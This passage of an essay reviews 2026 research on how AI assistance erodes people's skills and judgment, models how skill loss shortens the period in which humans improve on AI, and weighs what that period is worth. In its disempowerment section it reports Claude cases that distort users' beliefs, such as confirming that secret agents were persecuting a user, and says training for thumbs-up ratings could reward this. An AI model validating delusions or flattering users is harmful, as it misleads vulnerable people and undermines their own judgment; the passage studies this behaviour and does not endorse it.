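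*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026) reports several randomised trials with a total of 1,222 people, using tasks such as maths problems and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, but afterwards they did worse than people who had never had it and gave up more often. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get instant answers come to expect them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, reports that the harm was concentrated among people who asked the AI for solutions, and that those who asked for hints did better.

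The same review describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test and were not significantly faster. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) adds that people who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

Other trials found that AI helped people learn. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 people either an AI assistant or none, and those with the assistant later scored higher unaided. Most of the gain remained after a week. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews a trial by Gan and colleagues in which 95 students studied construction engineering with slides alone, with slides and AI, or with slides, AI and a structured way of asking it questions. The last group learned much more than the slides-only group, while AI without that structure made almost no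 difference.

The table puts the results on a common scale. The last column shows where an average person from the AI group would rank among 100 people from the group without AI, counting from the bottom and assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Who used AI | Later score without AI, in standard deviations | Rank out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 52 developers learning a code library | −0.74 | 23 |
| 1,222 people in trials of maths, reading and similar tasks | −0.42 | 34 |
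| Engineering students without guidance | +0.09 | 54 |
| 211 people with an AI assistant | +0.27 | 61 |
| Engineering students with guidance | +0.86 | 81 |

How people use AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, people who had the AI explain concepts kept their gains, and those who had it write text lost them. But people chose how to use it, and the more motivated ones may have asked for explanations. The engineering trial is stronger evidence on this point because the researchers chose at random who got guidance.

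Self-selection is an even bigger problem in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute without it, 11% fewer than the 3.86 solved by people who hadn't asked, but weaker solvers were probably more likely to ask. The study does show clearly that people's performance with AI overstates what they can do once it is gone.

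A human partner's most valuable skill is noticing the AI's mistakes. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compares 29 students who wrote programs with AI and 26 who wrote them without. The AI group finished one task in 5.9 minutes, compared with 11.4 for the other group. Right after the session, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of the code they had handed in, compared with 85% of the students who worked without AI. At a later test, 41% of the AI group could recall nothing, compared with 4% of the other group. It is unsurprising that people forget code they didn't write, but not knowing what is in a program makes it harder to find its errors.

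*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews research on whether people get better at checking claims after AI has helped them. In one study lasting several weeks, people were more accurate with AI, but the judgments they made before seeing its help didn't improve. Their accuracy on new items right after using AI fell from week to week.

These results are worrying, but they don't show that experienced workers lose skills for good. Most of the trials are short and involve people learning something new, so they measure what people fail to learn. An expert with 20 years of practice may forget very little. The review notes that the trials don't establish lasting skill loss, and it mentions an earlier study that found neither harm nor benefit after the AI was removed.

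The best long-run evidence it cites covers 26,811 Chinese secondary school students over 30 months. After they took up AI, their homework marks rose while their closed-book exam results fell, and they later did worse on entrance exams. The students weren't assigned to AI at random, so other differences between them could explain part of these results.

### Handing over judgment

People can also hand over decisions that they would want to make themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Douglas and Duvenaud co-wrote the study, which is the kind of research on users that Douglas had called for.

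The researchers call a person disempowered in a situation if she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgments that aren't really hers, or acts against her own values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. A conversation rarely reveals someone's real values, so the ratings mostly measure the potential for harm.

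Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's picture of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In a typical case, Claude enthusiastically confirmed that secret agents were persecuting the user. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases among them.

Signs of actual harm were even rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had taken an action that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message Claude wrote and regretting it. These figures are probably too low, since most people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't go back and tell it.

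Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use. For most paid work, then, losing skills is probably a greater danger than developing a distorted view of reality.

The study's data on user ratings suggest that steering will be harder. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A company that trains its AI to please users could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse, as could a centaur benchmark that rewards user satisfaction. Among rated conversations, such cases also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but one possible reason is a change in the kind of people who submit ratings.

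Losing a skill isn't always a loss of power. Hardly anyone can navigate by the stars now, but people with satellite navigation still get where they want to go. The important skills to keep are the ones people need to see what is true and to act on their own values. If people with AI outcompete people without it, but their work reflects their own values less and less, human influence could shrink even while people still have their jobs.

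### How lost skill shortens the period

A person improves on an AI's answers only if she fixes more wrong answers than she spoils right ones. This means that her chance of fixing a wrong answer, divided by her chance of spoiling a right one, must exceed the AI's odds of being right. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and she spoils 2% of the right answers. She must then fix more than 8% of the wrong ones to improve on the AI. If the AI's odds double every year and she still spoils 2%, that threshold also doubles every year.

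| Share of AI's errors she fixes | Her ratio | Years until the AI does better without her |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 3.3 |
| 40% | 20 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 10 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.3 |

Each time her ability to catch errors halves, she becomes redundant a year earlier. If the AI has taken over the practice that maintained her skill, she becomes less useful both because the AI improves and because she gets worse. As she catches fewer errors, her employer has less reason to let her check the work, so she gets even less practice and her skill can decline further.

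Training has the opposite effect, but it works just as slowly. Doubling the share of errors she catches would take a lot of effort and gain her one more year, or only six months if the AI's odds doubled every six months.

Whole professions face a slower version of this. Autor and Manyika note that research assistants, trainee surgeons and young pilots learn by doing the tasks that AI now takes over. Firms that hire fewer juniors today will have fewer experts to check the AI in ten years, though they may not need any by then.

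### What the extra time is worth

The value of the period can be broken down into four factors:

value = length × gain × share × worth

Length is how many years the period lasts. Gain is the extra work a person gets done with AI, so an uplift ratio of 1.5 is a gain of 0.5. Share is the fraction of people who get this uplift, and worth is the value of each unit of their extra work. Suppose the period lasts four years, a fifth of people have an uplift ratio of 1.5, and the extra work is ordinary work with a worth of 1. Multiplying these gives 4 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, or an average of 0.4 extra years of work per person in the population.

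| What changes | Length | Gain | Share | Worth | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 years | 0.5 | 20% | 1 | 0.40 |
| The period lasts six months longer | 4.5 years | 0.5 | 20% | 1 | 0.45 |
| The uplift ratio rises to 2 | 4 years | 1 | 20% | 1 | 0.80 |
| Three times as many people get uplift | 4 years | 0.5 | 60% | 1 | 1.20 |
| A tenth of the extra work has lasting results | 4 years | 0.5 | 20% | 1.4 | 0.56 |

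In the last row, a tenth of the effort goes to lasting work, such as a new vaccine or a better way of holding AI companies to account. Lasting work is worth 0.1 a year for 50 years, or 5 in total, so the average worth is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. This shift in effort adds more than three times as much value as prolonging the period by six months.

The factors also affect each other. If the only way to double the gain is to make AI more capable in general, and this halves the length of the period, the value stays at 0.4. If it shortens the period by more than half, the value falls. These numbers illustrate Greenblatt's objection. Laine replies that very fast progress would also give people much more uplift in the last year or so of human work, so a short period may still have value. Skill loss lowers both the gain and the length of the period.

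More uplift can also do more harm than good. People could use their extra capacity to automate each other's jobs faster, or a government could use it to build better surveillance. If the people who get the uplift are already powerful, a large gain could reduce everyone else's influence.

Greenblatt would rather use the time to give everyone an AI representative that faithfully pursues their interests. He also wants a law requiring AI companies to let outsiders adapt their models, so that people could choose whose version to trust. One objection is that the representatives would probably not arrive in time. As long as the user's skill still matters, a corporation's lawyers using AI will outmatch a worker with an AI adviser, and by the time skill stops mattering, the worker may have no power left to defend. Another objection is that one person's modest AI might do little against a government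 running tens of thousands of better ones.

Better institutions have the highest worth in this account only if they survive. If a new institution is worth 0.1 a year but powerful people dismantle it after five years, its total worth is 0.5, half that of ordinary work. Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that institutional reforms alone won't be stable once people have lost their economic value, so they also want to spread technology that keeps people economically relevant for as long as possible. Greenblatt gives spreading such technology low priority because he thinks it would gain very little time. If both views are right, the most worthwhile reforms are those that would be hard to reverse even for a government that no longer needed its citizens' work.
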